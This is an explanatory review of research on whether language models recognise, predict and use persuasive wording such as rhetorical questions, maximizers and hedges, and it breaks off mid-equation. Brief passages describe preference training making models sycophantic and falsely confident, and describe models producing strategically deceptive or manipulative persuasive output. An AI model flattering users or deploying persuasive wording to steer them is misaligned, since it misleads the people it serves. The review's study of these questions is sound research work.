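# Whether language models know and use the wording that persuades people

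## What it means for a model to know and use persuasive wording

Large language models are programs that learn to write by predicting text, and many people now read their output as advice or argument. A message can persuade readers through the facts it gives or through how it words them. Teachers of rhetoric have studied persuasive wording since Aristotle. Models are trained on a great deal of what those teachers and their students wrote, so they may have learned to word things persuasively.

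A plain notice might read, "The flu clinic on Mill Street is open on Saturday from nine to one, and the vaccine is free." Three rewordings of it follow.

- More confident: "The flu clinic on Mill Street is definitely open on Saturday from nine to one, and the vaccine is absolutely free."
- As a rhetorical question: "Who would turn down a free flu vaccine, with the clinic on Mill Street open on Saturday from nine to one?"
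- As a list of three: "At the Mill Street flu clinic the vaccine is free, the day is Saturday and the hours are nine to one."

All four versions give the same place, day, hours and price, but their meanings differ slightly. The question implies that refusing would be silly, and "definitely" suggests a doubt that nobody had raised. Most rewrites change the meaning a little in this way, which makes it harder to test the effect of wording alone.

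Each rewrite adds a *persuasive pattern*, a feature of wording or arrangement that people think makes a message more persuasive. A pattern with a recognised form, and usually a traditional name, is a *rhetorical device*. The taxonomy in *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) lists the rhetorical question as "erotema" and the list of three as "tricolon", and classifies both by how a claim is made rather than what it claims. Confident phrasing has a less definite form, but one common ingredient is easy to count. This is the *maximizer*, a word such as "absolutely" that states something at full strength. A persuasive pattern, as defined here, may not actually persuade. In the collections of arguments behind *Persuasion Index* (2026), a framework for scoring texts on their rhetorical features, rhetorical questions did not reliably distinguish the more persuasive arguments.

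*Persuasive language* is text that readers or raters judge to be trying to persuade, whether or not it succeeds. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) measured it in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*. They showed annotators 2,697 pairs of short texts, each an original and a model's rewrite, and asked which text used more persuasive language and by how much. Annotators like these would probably rank the rhetorical question first among the four clinic notices, but the clinic could not use their ratings to predict how many people would come.

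A *persuasive effect* is the measured change in readers' opinions or actions that a message causes. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasiveness as the difference between a reader's position before and after reading a text, and distinguishes it from whether readers say they found the text convincing. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) excludes studies that measured only the text.

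If the clinic handed out the four notices at random and one drew more people, the difference would be a *presentation effect*, the part of a persuasive effect that comes from how something is said while the facts stay the same. If the facts had varied too, the clinic would know that one notice worked better but not why. So it takes different evidence to show that a text looks persuasive, to show that it persuades people, and to show that its wording is the reason.

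### Reading the numbers

Five measures turn up again and again in this research.

- Opinion change in points is the average difference, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, between people who read a message and people who did not. Noels and colleagues cite a large study in which one static message from a model moved policy attitudes by about 6 points.
- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If nine notices in ten contain no rhetorical question, a model that always answers "none" agrees with a careful human 90 percent of the time and earns a kappa of 0.
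- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a classifier scores a random text with some property above a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another. If 20 of 100 readers of one notice come to the clinic and 10 of 100 readers of another, the ratio is (20/80)/(10/90), or 2.25, although attendance has only doubled.
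- Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

Odds ratios (OR) and d convert into each other through $d = \ln(OR) \times \sqrt{3}/\pi$. Dalmiere and colleagues used this formula to convert an earlier experiment's odds ratio of 1.81 into a d of 0.33 when planning their own. In their experiment, training a model on persuasive arguments raised attitude change by a d of 0.30, and a further round of training on preferred and rejected arguments added only 0.03.

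### Five senses of "knows"

Whether a model knows that a rhetorical question can sway readers depends on what counts as knowing. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a framework by H. Chen and colleagues that separates ability-based accounts of machine understanding, which require satisfactory behaviour, from model-based accounts, which require satisfactory internal representations. Persuasive wording needs a finer division, which the table sets out from the weakest sense to the strongest. In the table, "activations" are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and a "linear probe" is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether they carry a given property.

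| Sense | With the clinic notice | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | The model explains what a rhetorical question is | Correct definitions |
| Recognition | It picks out the version that contains one | Agreement with careful human labels on new texts, beyond chance |
| Prediction | It says which version will bring in more people | Forecasts that match the measured responses of real readers |
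| Encoding | Its activations carry the pattern, or the pattern's likely effect | A probe that works on new texts and is not just picking up length or topic |
| Use for a goal | It chooses the wording when the aim is attendance and drops it when the aim is a record | Output that changes with the goal while the facts stay fixed |

When a person can define a concept well, that is decent evidence that they understand it in other ways, such as being able to recognize examples. Someone who can state the rules of a haiku can nearly always recognize one, because people get haikus wrong in only a few ways and a correct definition rules those out. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this reasoning. Let $f$ be any way of sorting strings into valid and invalid examples of a concept, $f^*$ the correct way, and $F_h$ the set of ways in which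 people actually sort them. A set of questions is a "keystone" if any $f$ in $F_h$ that answers all of them correctly must be $f^*$. An exam built on keystones therefore works for people, but it works for models only if they get concepts wrong in the same ways people do, and nobody has a strong reason to expect that.

Mancoridis and colleagues then had seven models define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias, and asked the same models to classify, write and edit examples. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When a model had the definition right, it still failed 40 percent of the writing tasks and 40 percent of the editing tasks. The models got a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no classification questions wrong, which is reported as a failure rate of 0.55 because the scale doubles the error rate so that 1 means guessing.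 These models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are surely out of date. But *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) still found the weakness in one technical field, where models knew the vocabulary well but judged definitions unreliably.

A model that can recognize persuasive techniques can't necessarily predict their effects either. It might label every rhetorical question in a newspaper without being able to predict whether using one in a clinic's message would bring in more patients. Annotators can label the techniques, but measuring their effects requires data on how readers respond, which varies from reader to reader.

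A model can correctly predict which wording will persuade people without encoding persuasive wording in an internal representation that is active while it writes an ordinary reply. The prediction must come from something inside the model, but this may be a crude shortcut, such as favouring the longer text, or a calculation the model does only when someone asks for a forecast.

A model also does not always use what it encodes. *Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks in Patent Understanding* (2025) tests for unused knowledge by having models attempt a task first unaided, then with questions and answers they wrote themselves, and then with answers drawn from outside sources. If a model's own questions and answers help, it already had some of the knowledge but wasn't using it. If only the outside material helps, the knowledge was probably missing. *Elicitation*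 means getting a model to show or use knowledge it already has, through instructions, examples or light training.

A model can also use persuasive wording without recognising it. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) collected 51 debates, 38 of them between a person and a model. When the model had a set of debating rules to follow, 11 percent of participants reported changing their minds. Models then rated the transcripts on criteria such as whether a speaker had given reasons and how strong the arguments were. Their raw agreement with human annotators reached 81 percent on one criterion, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.6 down to 0.0. De Wynter and Yuan conclude that an agent can keep up a convincing debate without showing that it knows what it is talking about. That is plausible, but the models that rated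 the transcripts were not the ones that had debated, so the study does not show that any single model persuades without recognising how. It also tested the structure of arguments rather than their wording.

### Habit and exploitation

A model *exploits* a persuasive pattern when its use of the pattern depends on the goal. Suppose someone asks a model to write the clinic notice twice, once for a poster meant to bring people in and once for the council's register of opening hours. The model is exploiting the phrase "absolutely free" if it uses it on the poster but not in the register, whereas using it in both would be a habit of style.

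In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) call deceptive output strategic when it is sensitive to rewards, incentives or instructions, so that the same system gives true answers when those favor the truth. They note that the distinction could extend to persuasion. The definition is attractive because one can apply it without deciding whether a model has intentions, by changing the goal and seeing what happens to the text.

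This test is also fairly easy to pass, because a model asked for an advertisement can imitate other advertisements without knowing which of their techniques work. It is better to compare two texts of the same genre, such as a poster meant to fill a clinic and a poster meant only to inform, than to compare a poster with a register. Even then, a shift in wording shows only that the goal affects the model's choice. Judging whether the choice was a good one requires tests of prediction and evidence from readers.

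A word like "absolutely" can sway a reader just as much when the model uses it everywhere out of habit. The distinction between habit and exploitation matters most for testing. Testers who sample only persuasive requests will mistake habits for exploitation, and they will miss exploitation if they sample only neutral ones.

### How a model could acquire the knowledge

Jones and Bergen give three reasons why a model might produce text that appears persuasive: its training text contained examples, later training rewarded it for persuading, or it has learned that an instruction such as "persuade X" goes with a certain kind of text. The very large body of text used in the first stage of training includes many advertisements and debates, along with manuals on how to write them. It can also include people's reactions, such as the replies to an argument in a forum thread. *Measuring and Improving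 Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) gives an idea of how much of this material exists. It used 1.57 million training pairs of promotional tweets. The two tweets in each pair were by the same author, close together in time and similar in meaning, but one had drawn far more likes. Likes are a poor measure of whether a tweet changed anyone's mind, but they do carry information about wording.

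The next stage, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, affects style more directly. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer $R$ a score $W(R)$ such that the probability that people prefer $R_1$ to $R_2$ is $\sigma(W(R_1) - W(R_2))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training then makes the language model more likely to give answers that score well. Much of what users notice afterwards is the model's manner, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions warmth and heavy use of lists and formatting.

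People prefer some styles of answer, and reward models can exaggerate those preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that when only one answer had list-style formatting, annotators picked it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon the figure was only 54.4 percent. Yet on controlled pairs that differed mainly in jargon, reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time, and the same was true for vagueness. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show when training will make a model agree more with the user's stated beliefs. To a first approximation, this happens if, among the answers the model already gives, the agreeable ones earn more reward on average. The same reasoning should apply to confident words like "definitely"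 and "absolutely". *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that it does, because raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged and more accurate one, but the paper offers no new measurements to support this.

The feedback used in preference training doesn't record whether anybody changed their mind. Raters reward answers for being helpful or well presented, so this training could leave a model with a habit of writing in a polished, confident style but very little knowledge of what persuades people.

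### Two routes to a changed mind

Much of the later research relies on the *elaboration likelihood model*, a psychological theory that Petty and Cacioppo proposed in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986) to explain decades of contradictory findings. Nearly every variable studied, even the speaker's expertise, had increased persuasion in some experiments, reduced it in others and made no difference in the rest.

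The elaboration likelihood model explains persuasion in terms of *elaboration*, which is how carefully a person thinks about the information relevant to an issue. A reader on the central route weighs the merits of the arguments, while a reader on the peripheral route relies on a simple cue, such as an attractive source or the number of arguments. The two routes are ends of a continuum, and a reader's place on it depends on motivation (whether the issue concerns them) and ability (whether they have the time and background to follow the arguments). As elaboration falls, cues have more influence and arguments have less. The theory also predicts that attitudes formed by the central route last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behavior better.

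A single feature of wording can serve as an argument or as a cue, or it can change how much the reader thinks. Blankenship and Craig (2006) show the last of these effects in *Rhetorical Question Use and Resistance to Persuasion*. They gave 115 students an editorial in favour of nuclear power, with either strong or weak arguments. For half of the students, they ended each of the editorial's three paragraphs with a rhetorical question. Average attitudes on a nine-point scale were as follows.

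| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| No rhetorical questions | 6.43 | 6.11 |
| Rhetorical questions | 6.66 | 5.30 |

Students told good arguments from bad ones when the editorial included the questions, but barely did without them. The questions seem to have made people think, which helped the strong editorial slightly and hurt the weak one much more. Blankenship and Craig review earlier work that found nearly the reverse for topics that mattered to the listeners. People who were already paying attention found the questions distracting and processed the message less. Whether a clinic benefits from asking "Who would turn down a free flu vaccine?" may therefore depend on who is reading and how good its reasons are.

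Petty and Cacioppo's theory has a known weakness. They identify strong arguments by the favourable thoughts those arguments produce in people, so the finding that strong arguments persuade better is close to true by definition. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) likens it to discovering that bachelors are unmarried. The theory predicts how a rhetorical question will affect a strong argument and a weak one, but someone has to test the clinic's arguments on readers first to learn which kind they are.

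## Establishing which wordings persuade people

To judge whether a model correctly predicts the effect of a rhetorical question, testers need to know what effect rhetorical questions have on people. Much of the popular advice about persuasive wording has little research behind it, and models are trained on that advice. Testers who believe it will give a model credit for repeating it. Evidence about people also shows how predictable these effects are, and so what score to expect from a model that understands them well.

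The evidence comes from controlled experiments, natural records of success and raters' opinions. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one feature of a message, decide at random who sees which version, and compare what people then think or do. Only this design can show that the wording caused a difference. The feature must be defined precisely, and O'Keefe, a communication researcher, argues that researchers should define it by what is in the text, never by its effect on readers. Otherwise the research becomes circular, like Petty and Cacioppo's account of strong arguments. People who test models have another reason to follow this advice, because they can count a feature in a model's output only if they can find it in the text.

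A natural record is a collection of real messages with some sign of whether each one worked, such as a sale or a public change of mind. These records can be very large, and the people in them had their own reasons to care. But successful messages usually differ from unsuccessful ones in their facts and timing as well as their wording. Researchers can avoid this problem by editing the wording of real messages and testing the edited versions in an experiment, as some have done with consumer complaints.

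Raters' opinions are the cheapest evidence to collect, but they measure how persuasive a message seems rather than whether it changes minds. Researchers often defend ratings on the grounds that people who rate a message as convincing also tend to change their minds, but that correlation can hold even when the ratings are useless for choosing between messages. For example, people who like clinics might rate every clinic notice highly and turn up, while people who dislike clinics rate every notice poorly and stay at home. The ratings would then predict who comes, but not which notice works better. When researchers checked 151 pairs of messages directly, the message that people had rated as more persuasive was more effective in 58 percent of pairs, which is not reliably better than chance.

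### The copying machine

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known experiment on the effect of a single word. It tested whether people attend to the content of a request or only to its form. An experimenter in a library at the City University of New York waited until somebody was about to pay for photocopies, then asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", and the rest heard a real one, "because I'm in a rush".

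Everybody at a photocopier has to make copies, so the listener learns nothing from the empty reason. The empty reason should work no better than giving no reason if people attend to content, but as well as the real one if they habitually grant any request that comes with a reason. Langer and colleagues expected people to follow this habit for small favours but not big ones. They called the favour small when the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big when the experimenter had more. The table shows how many of the 120 people agreed.

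| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Big favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, but for big favours it had no effect. Most retellings leave out the result for big favours. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* reports only the small-favour figures of 60, 93 and 94 percent, and says they were for a request to copy five pages, although the size of the favour depended on how many pages the other person had.

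Even the result in the first row is uncertain. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the figures. With small and big favours combined, the rates are 37.5 percent for no reason, 50 percent for the empty reason and 62.5 percent for the real one. The empty reason therefore raises the rate by 12.5 percentage points over no reason, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 11 points. For small favours alone, the increase is 33 points with a standard error of 14. That just passes the usual test of significance, but Gelman points out that researchers who have noisy data and many possible comparisons will often find one that passes, though Langer and colleagues say they had predicted this one. Another problem is that the man who ran half of the sessions knew what they hoped to find.

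Folkes reported a partial replication in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). People at copying machines agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", which suggests that they were weighing the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result. Folkes had changed some of the wording, so this does not refute the first experiment. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Gelman notes that this claim is much weaker than the one in business books, which treat "because" as a magic word. A model that recommends "because" as a magic word has learned a popular story, and a tester shouldn't count its answer as knowledge of what persuades people.

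### Changed minds on ChangeMyView

Natural records can be thousands of times larger than the copier experiment. Researchers on persuasive language most often use the one from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, explain their reasons and invite others to argue. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with the Greek letter delta and says what changed. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected more than 20,000 of these discussions from 2013 to 2015.

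To separate wording from content, they paired each reply that won a delta with a losing reply from the same discussion. They chose the loser whose vocabulary was closest to the winner's, measured by the Jaccard similarity

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in the two replies, leaving out very common words such as "the". The two replies in a pair therefore answer the same person about the same opinion in similar terms. Tan and colleagues looked for patterns in 3,456 pairs and tested them on 807 later ones.

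The pairing holds content only roughly constant. In one pair, the original poster wanted to let people drive at any speed that felt comfortable. One reply asked who would define reckless driving and how insurers would assign blame. The other described driving at 65 miles an hour and coming up behind a car doing 40, with barely any time to react. The second reply won the delta. It is more vivid but also makes a different argument, so nobody can tell from this pair whether the vividness mattered.

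Length is another complication, because the longer of two opening replies wins about 60 percent of the time and longer replies contain more of almost everything. Winning replies contained more hedges, question marks, examples and bullet points. To control for length, Tan and colleagues cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Three of the remaining differences were that winners linked to more outside sources, used calmer words, and shared fewer content words with the original post. The difference in hedges disappeared, but that doesn't prove hedges were irrelevant, since the cut also removed much of the text. Question marks and bullet points could not be checked this way.

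The comparison between a reply's words and the original poster's words was the most useful. A classifier that used only this comparison picked the winner in 65.1 percent of the later pairs, against 59.6 percent for one that used only the reply's words. In busy discussions, the first two people to reply were also three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of the features they found cause people to change their minds.

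A delta is also a coarse measure. *Change My View?* (2026), which reuses the same data, distinguishes between posters who abandon a view, qualify it, or merely concede a good point. The forum uses the same symbol for all three. The data include only deltas given by the original poster, and smaller shifts probably go unrecorded. The forum's posters are also fluent in English and have volunteered to have their minds changed. Researchers have kept using the forum despite these limitations, most recently in a 2026 comparison of models' judgments with people's.

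### What a thousand experiments add up to

One experiment on one message can easily mislead, so it helps to combine many. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) gathered 30 meta-analyses, each pooling experiments on one choice a writer faces, such as whether to tell a story or use a metaphor. Together, the meta-analyses cover 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each effect size is a correlation, $r$, between the version people received and how much it persuaded them. When the two groups are equal in size, a small $r$ is about half of Cohen's d.

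The median of the 30 average effects was an $r$ of 0.10, or a d of about 0.20. O'Keefe and Hoeken compare this to a difference of three points on an IQ test. The true figure may be lower, because researchers are more likely to publish experiments that found an effect.

The variation around these averages matters more for anyone testing a model. A *prediction interval* gives the plausible range for the effect in the next study, rather than for the average effect, as a confidence interval does. For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval included both positive and negative values, so the version that does better on average will sometimes do worse. The two exceptions were the amount of evidence in the message, which is mostly a matter of content, and "disrupt-then-reframe", a sales technique that briefly confuses the listener with an odd phrase and then immediately gives a reason to agree.

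Averages can hide the conditions under which a device works. For example, Blankenship and Craig found that rhetorical questions hurt weak arguments more than they help strong ones. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked for such conditions and found that they helped very little. Even when they picked the most favourable condition for each choice, the average $r$ typically rose by only 0.06, and most of the prediction intervals still included zero. However, they could do this for just 15 of the 30 choices, because the others had too few studies, and they mostly examined conditions that are easy to code from a published report, such as the medium. Subtler conditions may still explain much of the variation, as O'Keefe and Hoeken accept.

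They also accept that small effects can matter, for example in a close election. Their figures are for the difference between two versions of a message, so both versions could be very persuasive even when the difference is small. But the figures do rule out confident general advice about which version to use.

The prediction intervals also give a rough idea of how well a forecaster could do by knowing only the average effects. If the true effects in new settings follow a bell curve that fits the published interval, a forecaster who always picks the version that does better on average would be right about 57 percent of the time for intense language, 78 percent for rhetorical questions, 84 percent for vivid wording and 99 percent for the amount of evidence. Scores against real experiments would be lower, because small samples sometimes make the worse version look better. A model that consistently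 beats these percentages must be using something about the particular message or its readers.

Small samples are a serious problem in this field. A study needs about 780 participants to have the conventional 80 percent chance of detecting an $r$ of 0.10, but the median study in the review had 161. Most experiments also use only one message for each version. O'Keefe and Hoeken liken this to studying how men and women differ by comparing one man with one woman.

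### One set of features across four collections

Meta-analyses cover only the choices that researchers have tested many times. *Persuasion Index* measures many features at once in texts whose success researchers have already recorded. Its 15 dimensions follow Aristotle's division of persuasion into appeals to reason (e.g. evidence and logic), character (e.g. politeness and authority) and emotion (e.g. sentiment and urgency). The dimensions divide into 55 narrower features, which a program detects with word lists and simple rules. Most features get a score of $1 - e^{-0.5r}$, where $r$ here is the number of matches per 100 words, so two matches give about 0.63 and each further match adds less. Human judges who did not know the scores agreed with the program about which of two texts had more of a dimension in 86.2 percent of 289 comparisons.

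The index's creators then tried to predict success from the 55 features in four collections of English arguments.

| Collection | Items | What counts as success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKPConvArg1 | 11,650 | People judge it the more convincing of two arguments | 77.5% |
| IBM Argument Quality | 14,003 | It has the higher quality rating of two arguments | 59.0% |
| ChangeMyView | 8,526 | The original poster awards a delta | 58.5% |
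| Anthropic Persuasion | 3,882 | A reader's attitude moves by more than one point | 53.3% |

The only high score is for a collection of raters' opinions. The lowest is for data released by the AI company Anthropic, the one collection that measured attitudes before and after reading, and that result is even weaker than it looks. Judging by the published figures, only about a third of its cases were successes, so a program that always answered "not persuasive" would have been right about 67 percent of the time, although it would never have found a persuasive argument. The features seem to capture what makes an argument look convincing better than they capture what changes minds. The IBM result complicates this, since those labels are also opinions and the index predicts them poorly.

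One of the 15 dimensions, engagement, covers personal pronouns, direct address to the reader, storytelling and rhetorical questions. Its coefficient was negative in all four collections, so arguments with a higher density of these devices were, if anything, less successful. *Persuasion Index* suggests that counting pronouns may be a poor way to detect whether a reader feels involved, which seems right. Because the dimension combines several devices, its coefficient is weak evidence about rhetorical questions in particular. Tan and colleagues found more second-person pronouns in winning replies, but they counted the total, which rises with length, while the index measures density.

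The features associated with success also varied by topic. *Persuasion Index* reports that evidence and explicit argument mattered more for policy questions, while emotion and talk of consequences mattered more for interpersonal ones. In a debate about banning plastic bottles, evidence had by far the largest coefficient, at 1.48. In a debate about whether a bad father is better than none, discussing the consequences of each choice had a coefficient of 0.75.

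This contrast is tentative. It relies on the five topics, out of 16 in UKPConvArg1, where the predictions were most accurate. One of the "interpersonal" topics, a dispute over who deserves credit as a founder, is a question about history, and its coefficient for consequences was negative. Logic, supposedly a strength of policy arguments, had the largest coefficient of all in the debate about fathers. The labels are also opinions about which argument is more convincing, so at best the contrast describes what people find convincing on different topics.

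### Familiar devices one by one

People notice confidence more often than any other device in models' writing. The closest thing to a meta-analysis of maximizers such as "absolutely" is the one on intense language in O'Keefe and Hoeken's collection. Across 15 studies, the average $r$ was 0.018, which is close to zero, with a prediction interval from −0.195 to 0.230. Strong wording may therefore help or hurt in a given case, but there is no sign that it helps in general. Tan and colleagues found that winning replies used calmer words, which also suggests that strong wording has no general advantage, although calm words can still be confident.

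Experiments on hedging have had similar results. *Variations of Standpoint Explicitness in Advertising* (2010) describes earlier studies that compared advertising claims such as "always helps you breathe freely" with hedged versions such as "in most cases". One study used texts for four products and another used eight claims about cosmetics, and both found the two forms equally persuasive. Writers who correct false claims on social media must also decide whether to hedge, because a hedge is polite but may cast doubt on the correction. Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), in *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, found that the style of a correction had minimal effect. The two settings are quite different, which makes the shared result more credible. A hedge also changes what a sentence claims, so a writer who removes one to sound confident may make a true statement false without making it more persuasive.

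For rhetorical questions, the meta-analysis covers 18 studies and gives an average $r$ of 0.059. The confidence interval runs from 0.001 to 0.116, so the average is probably above zero, but only slightly. The prediction interval runs from −0.103 to 0.218, so a clinic that asks "Who would turn down a free flu vaccine?" can expect a small benefit at best and might lose some patients.

Vivid messages probably persuade a little better than pallid ones on average, but concrete wording may not be the reason. Across 37 studies, the average advantage for vivid messages was $r$ = 0.150, the largest among the devices considered here, although the prediction interval runs from −0.168 to 0.440. A writer who makes a message vivid often adds details as well as concrete words, and the details may explain the effect. Tan and colleagues measured concreteness directly, by scoring words for how far they name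 things that people can perceive, so that "hamburger" scores higher than "justice". They found no significant difference in concreteness between winning and losing replies.

People rate repeated statements as truer than comparable new ones, although repetition adds no evidence for them (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021, *The Trajectory of Truth*). This effect on belief in single statements is well established, but it may not extend to support for a policy. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarises research in which repeated messages about climate change increased support for action among people who viewed scientific authority favourably, but reduced it among those who did not.

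Few experiments come as close as those on rhyme to changing a text's wording without changing its meaning. In *The Keats heuristic* (1999), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh showed people unfamiliar sayings in two versions, such as "Woes unite foes" and "Woes unite enemies". People found the versions equally easy to understand but judged the rhyming ones more accurate. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), the same researchers used sayings such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" and found that cautioning readers reduced the advantage of rhyme. However, nobody's opinion was at stake in these experiments, and a vague saying about human nature is easy to accept or reject on a whim.

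The 30 choices that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed do not include the list of three, repetition or rhyme, so a tester has much less evidence for scoring a model's beliefs about any of these three. The table gives the evidence for each device, with prediction intervals in brackets where a meta-analysis reports them.

| Pattern | Best evidence | Result | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense wording, including maximizers | 15 studies in O’Keefe and Hoeken | $r$ = 0.018 (−0.195 to 0.230) | Fairly firm that there is no general advantage |
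| Hedging | Martel and colleagues; advertising experiments | Little or no difference | Moderate, from two settings |
| Rhetorical questions | 18 studies in O’Keefe and Hoeken | $r$ = 0.059 (−0.103 to 0.218) | Weak, and the direction varies |
| Vivid wording | 37 studies in O’Keefe and Hoeken | $r$ = 0.150 (−0.168 to 0.440) | Moderate for vividness, weak for concrete words alone |
| Repetition | Henderson and colleagues | Statements seem truer | Firm for perceived truth, weak for opinions on policy |
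| Rhyme | McGlone and Tofighbakhsh | Sayings seem more accurate | Moderate for sayings, unknown for arguments |
| "Because" with an empty reason | Langer and colleagues | 93% against 60% for small favours, 24% in both groups for big ones | Weak |

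## Testing whether a model can tell what will persuade

To test whether a model can predict persuasion, a tester needs texts with measured effects on people. The tester hides the outcomes and asks the model to judge one text at a time or to choose between two. For the clinic, the tester would hand out the notices, count who comes, and then ask the model which notice brought in more people.

A score means little until the tester compares it with what a model could score without any skill. Random guessing between two texts is right about 50 percent of the time, but always choosing the more common answer can score much higher. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) used records of 337 real tests of web-page designs. The new design had won 76 percent of them, so a program that always answered "new" would be right 76 percent of the time. Simple rules about the text can also beat guessing.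 On ChangeMyView, the forum where posters award a delta to replies that change their minds, choosing the longer of two opening replies is right about 60 percent of the time. Giving people the same task also helps, because their scores show how well an ordinary reader can do.

### Recognising devices and strategies

It is easier to test whether a model recognizes a persuasive strategy than whether it can predict what will persuade. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) compares GPT-4o's strategy labels for 300 sentences with the majority vote of 9 to 11 people. Agreement (kappa) was 0.62 overall but varied a lot by strategy, from 0.79 for Socratic questioning to 0.58 for rational persuasion, 0.45 for highlighting harms and 0.24 for stories and metaphors.

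Raw agreement between the model and people on stories and metaphors was 98 percent, which makes the result look better because almost none of the sentences contained either. The percentages imply that people labelled three sentences as a story or metaphor and the model labelled five, with one in common. Three examples are far too few to show how well a model recognises metaphors, so anyone testing for a rare device has to collect extra examples of it.

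People also disagree about these labels, which limits how well any model can score. For *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026), two people labeled 100 forum replies for appeals to reason, emotion and credibility. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.66. GPT-5.1 agreed with one at 0.57 and the other at 0.74, so it did about as well as a third person might.

Better instructions help somewhat. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, asked four models which of six persuasion strategies appeared in news articles that people had already labelled. They measured F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. F1 rose from 0.66 with a bare yes-or-no question to 0.72 when the models received a definition, wrote an analysis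 and then scored the strategy from 1 to 10. Some of this gain probably came from tuning the score at which a strategy counted as present. For "manipulative wording", the best cut-off for three of the four models was zero, below the lowest possible score, so the tuned rule labelled every article manipulative.

Explaining how a stylistic effect works is harder than labelling it. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 236 questions written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. Even the strongest models struggled with literary style and ambiguity, although they did well on logical relations between statements.

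Even good labels for persuasion strategies may explain little about whether people are persuaded. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) used 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to get another to donate to Save the Children. Three models sorted 10,600 conversational turns into 41 strategies and agreed with one another at a kappa between 0.38 and 0.54. An expert accepted 84 of 100 labels, but this was a lenient check because the expert reviewed the model's answers instead of labelling from scratch. The categories of strategy used in a conversation explained only about 1.5 percent of the variation in whether people donated.

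Petrova and colleagues did find one striking difference, with people donating in 33 percent of the conversations that contained an attempt to induce guilt and in 56 percent of the others. The gap was about the same size whichever model's labels were used, even though all three models agreed that guilt was present in only 16 conversations. But persuaders may have turned to guilt because they were already failing, so these data can't show that guilt made people less likely to donate.

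### Eight models and 3,016 pairs of replies

The main experiment by Chen and colleagues is the most direct test of whether models can predict which real arguments will persuade. They took posts from the ChangeMyView collection where an opening reply had earned a delta without further discussion. They paired each of these replies with a randomly chosen failed reply to the same post, which gave 3,016 pairs from 2,262 posts. Eight models, ranging from GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, to GPT-5.5, then judged each reply on its own.

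Each model received two prompts. In the first-person version, the model played the poster and decided whether the reply had changed its view, counting either a substantial adjustment or a complete reversal as a change. In the third-person version, the model predicted, as an outside observer, whether the reply had changed the poster's view.

Under the first-person prompt, agreement with the real posters ranged from a kappa of 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. These numbers are easier to read as error rates. Half of the replies had won a delta, so a model that says "yes" to any fraction $q$ of them would agree with the posters by chance at a rate of

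$$p_e = 0.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5$$

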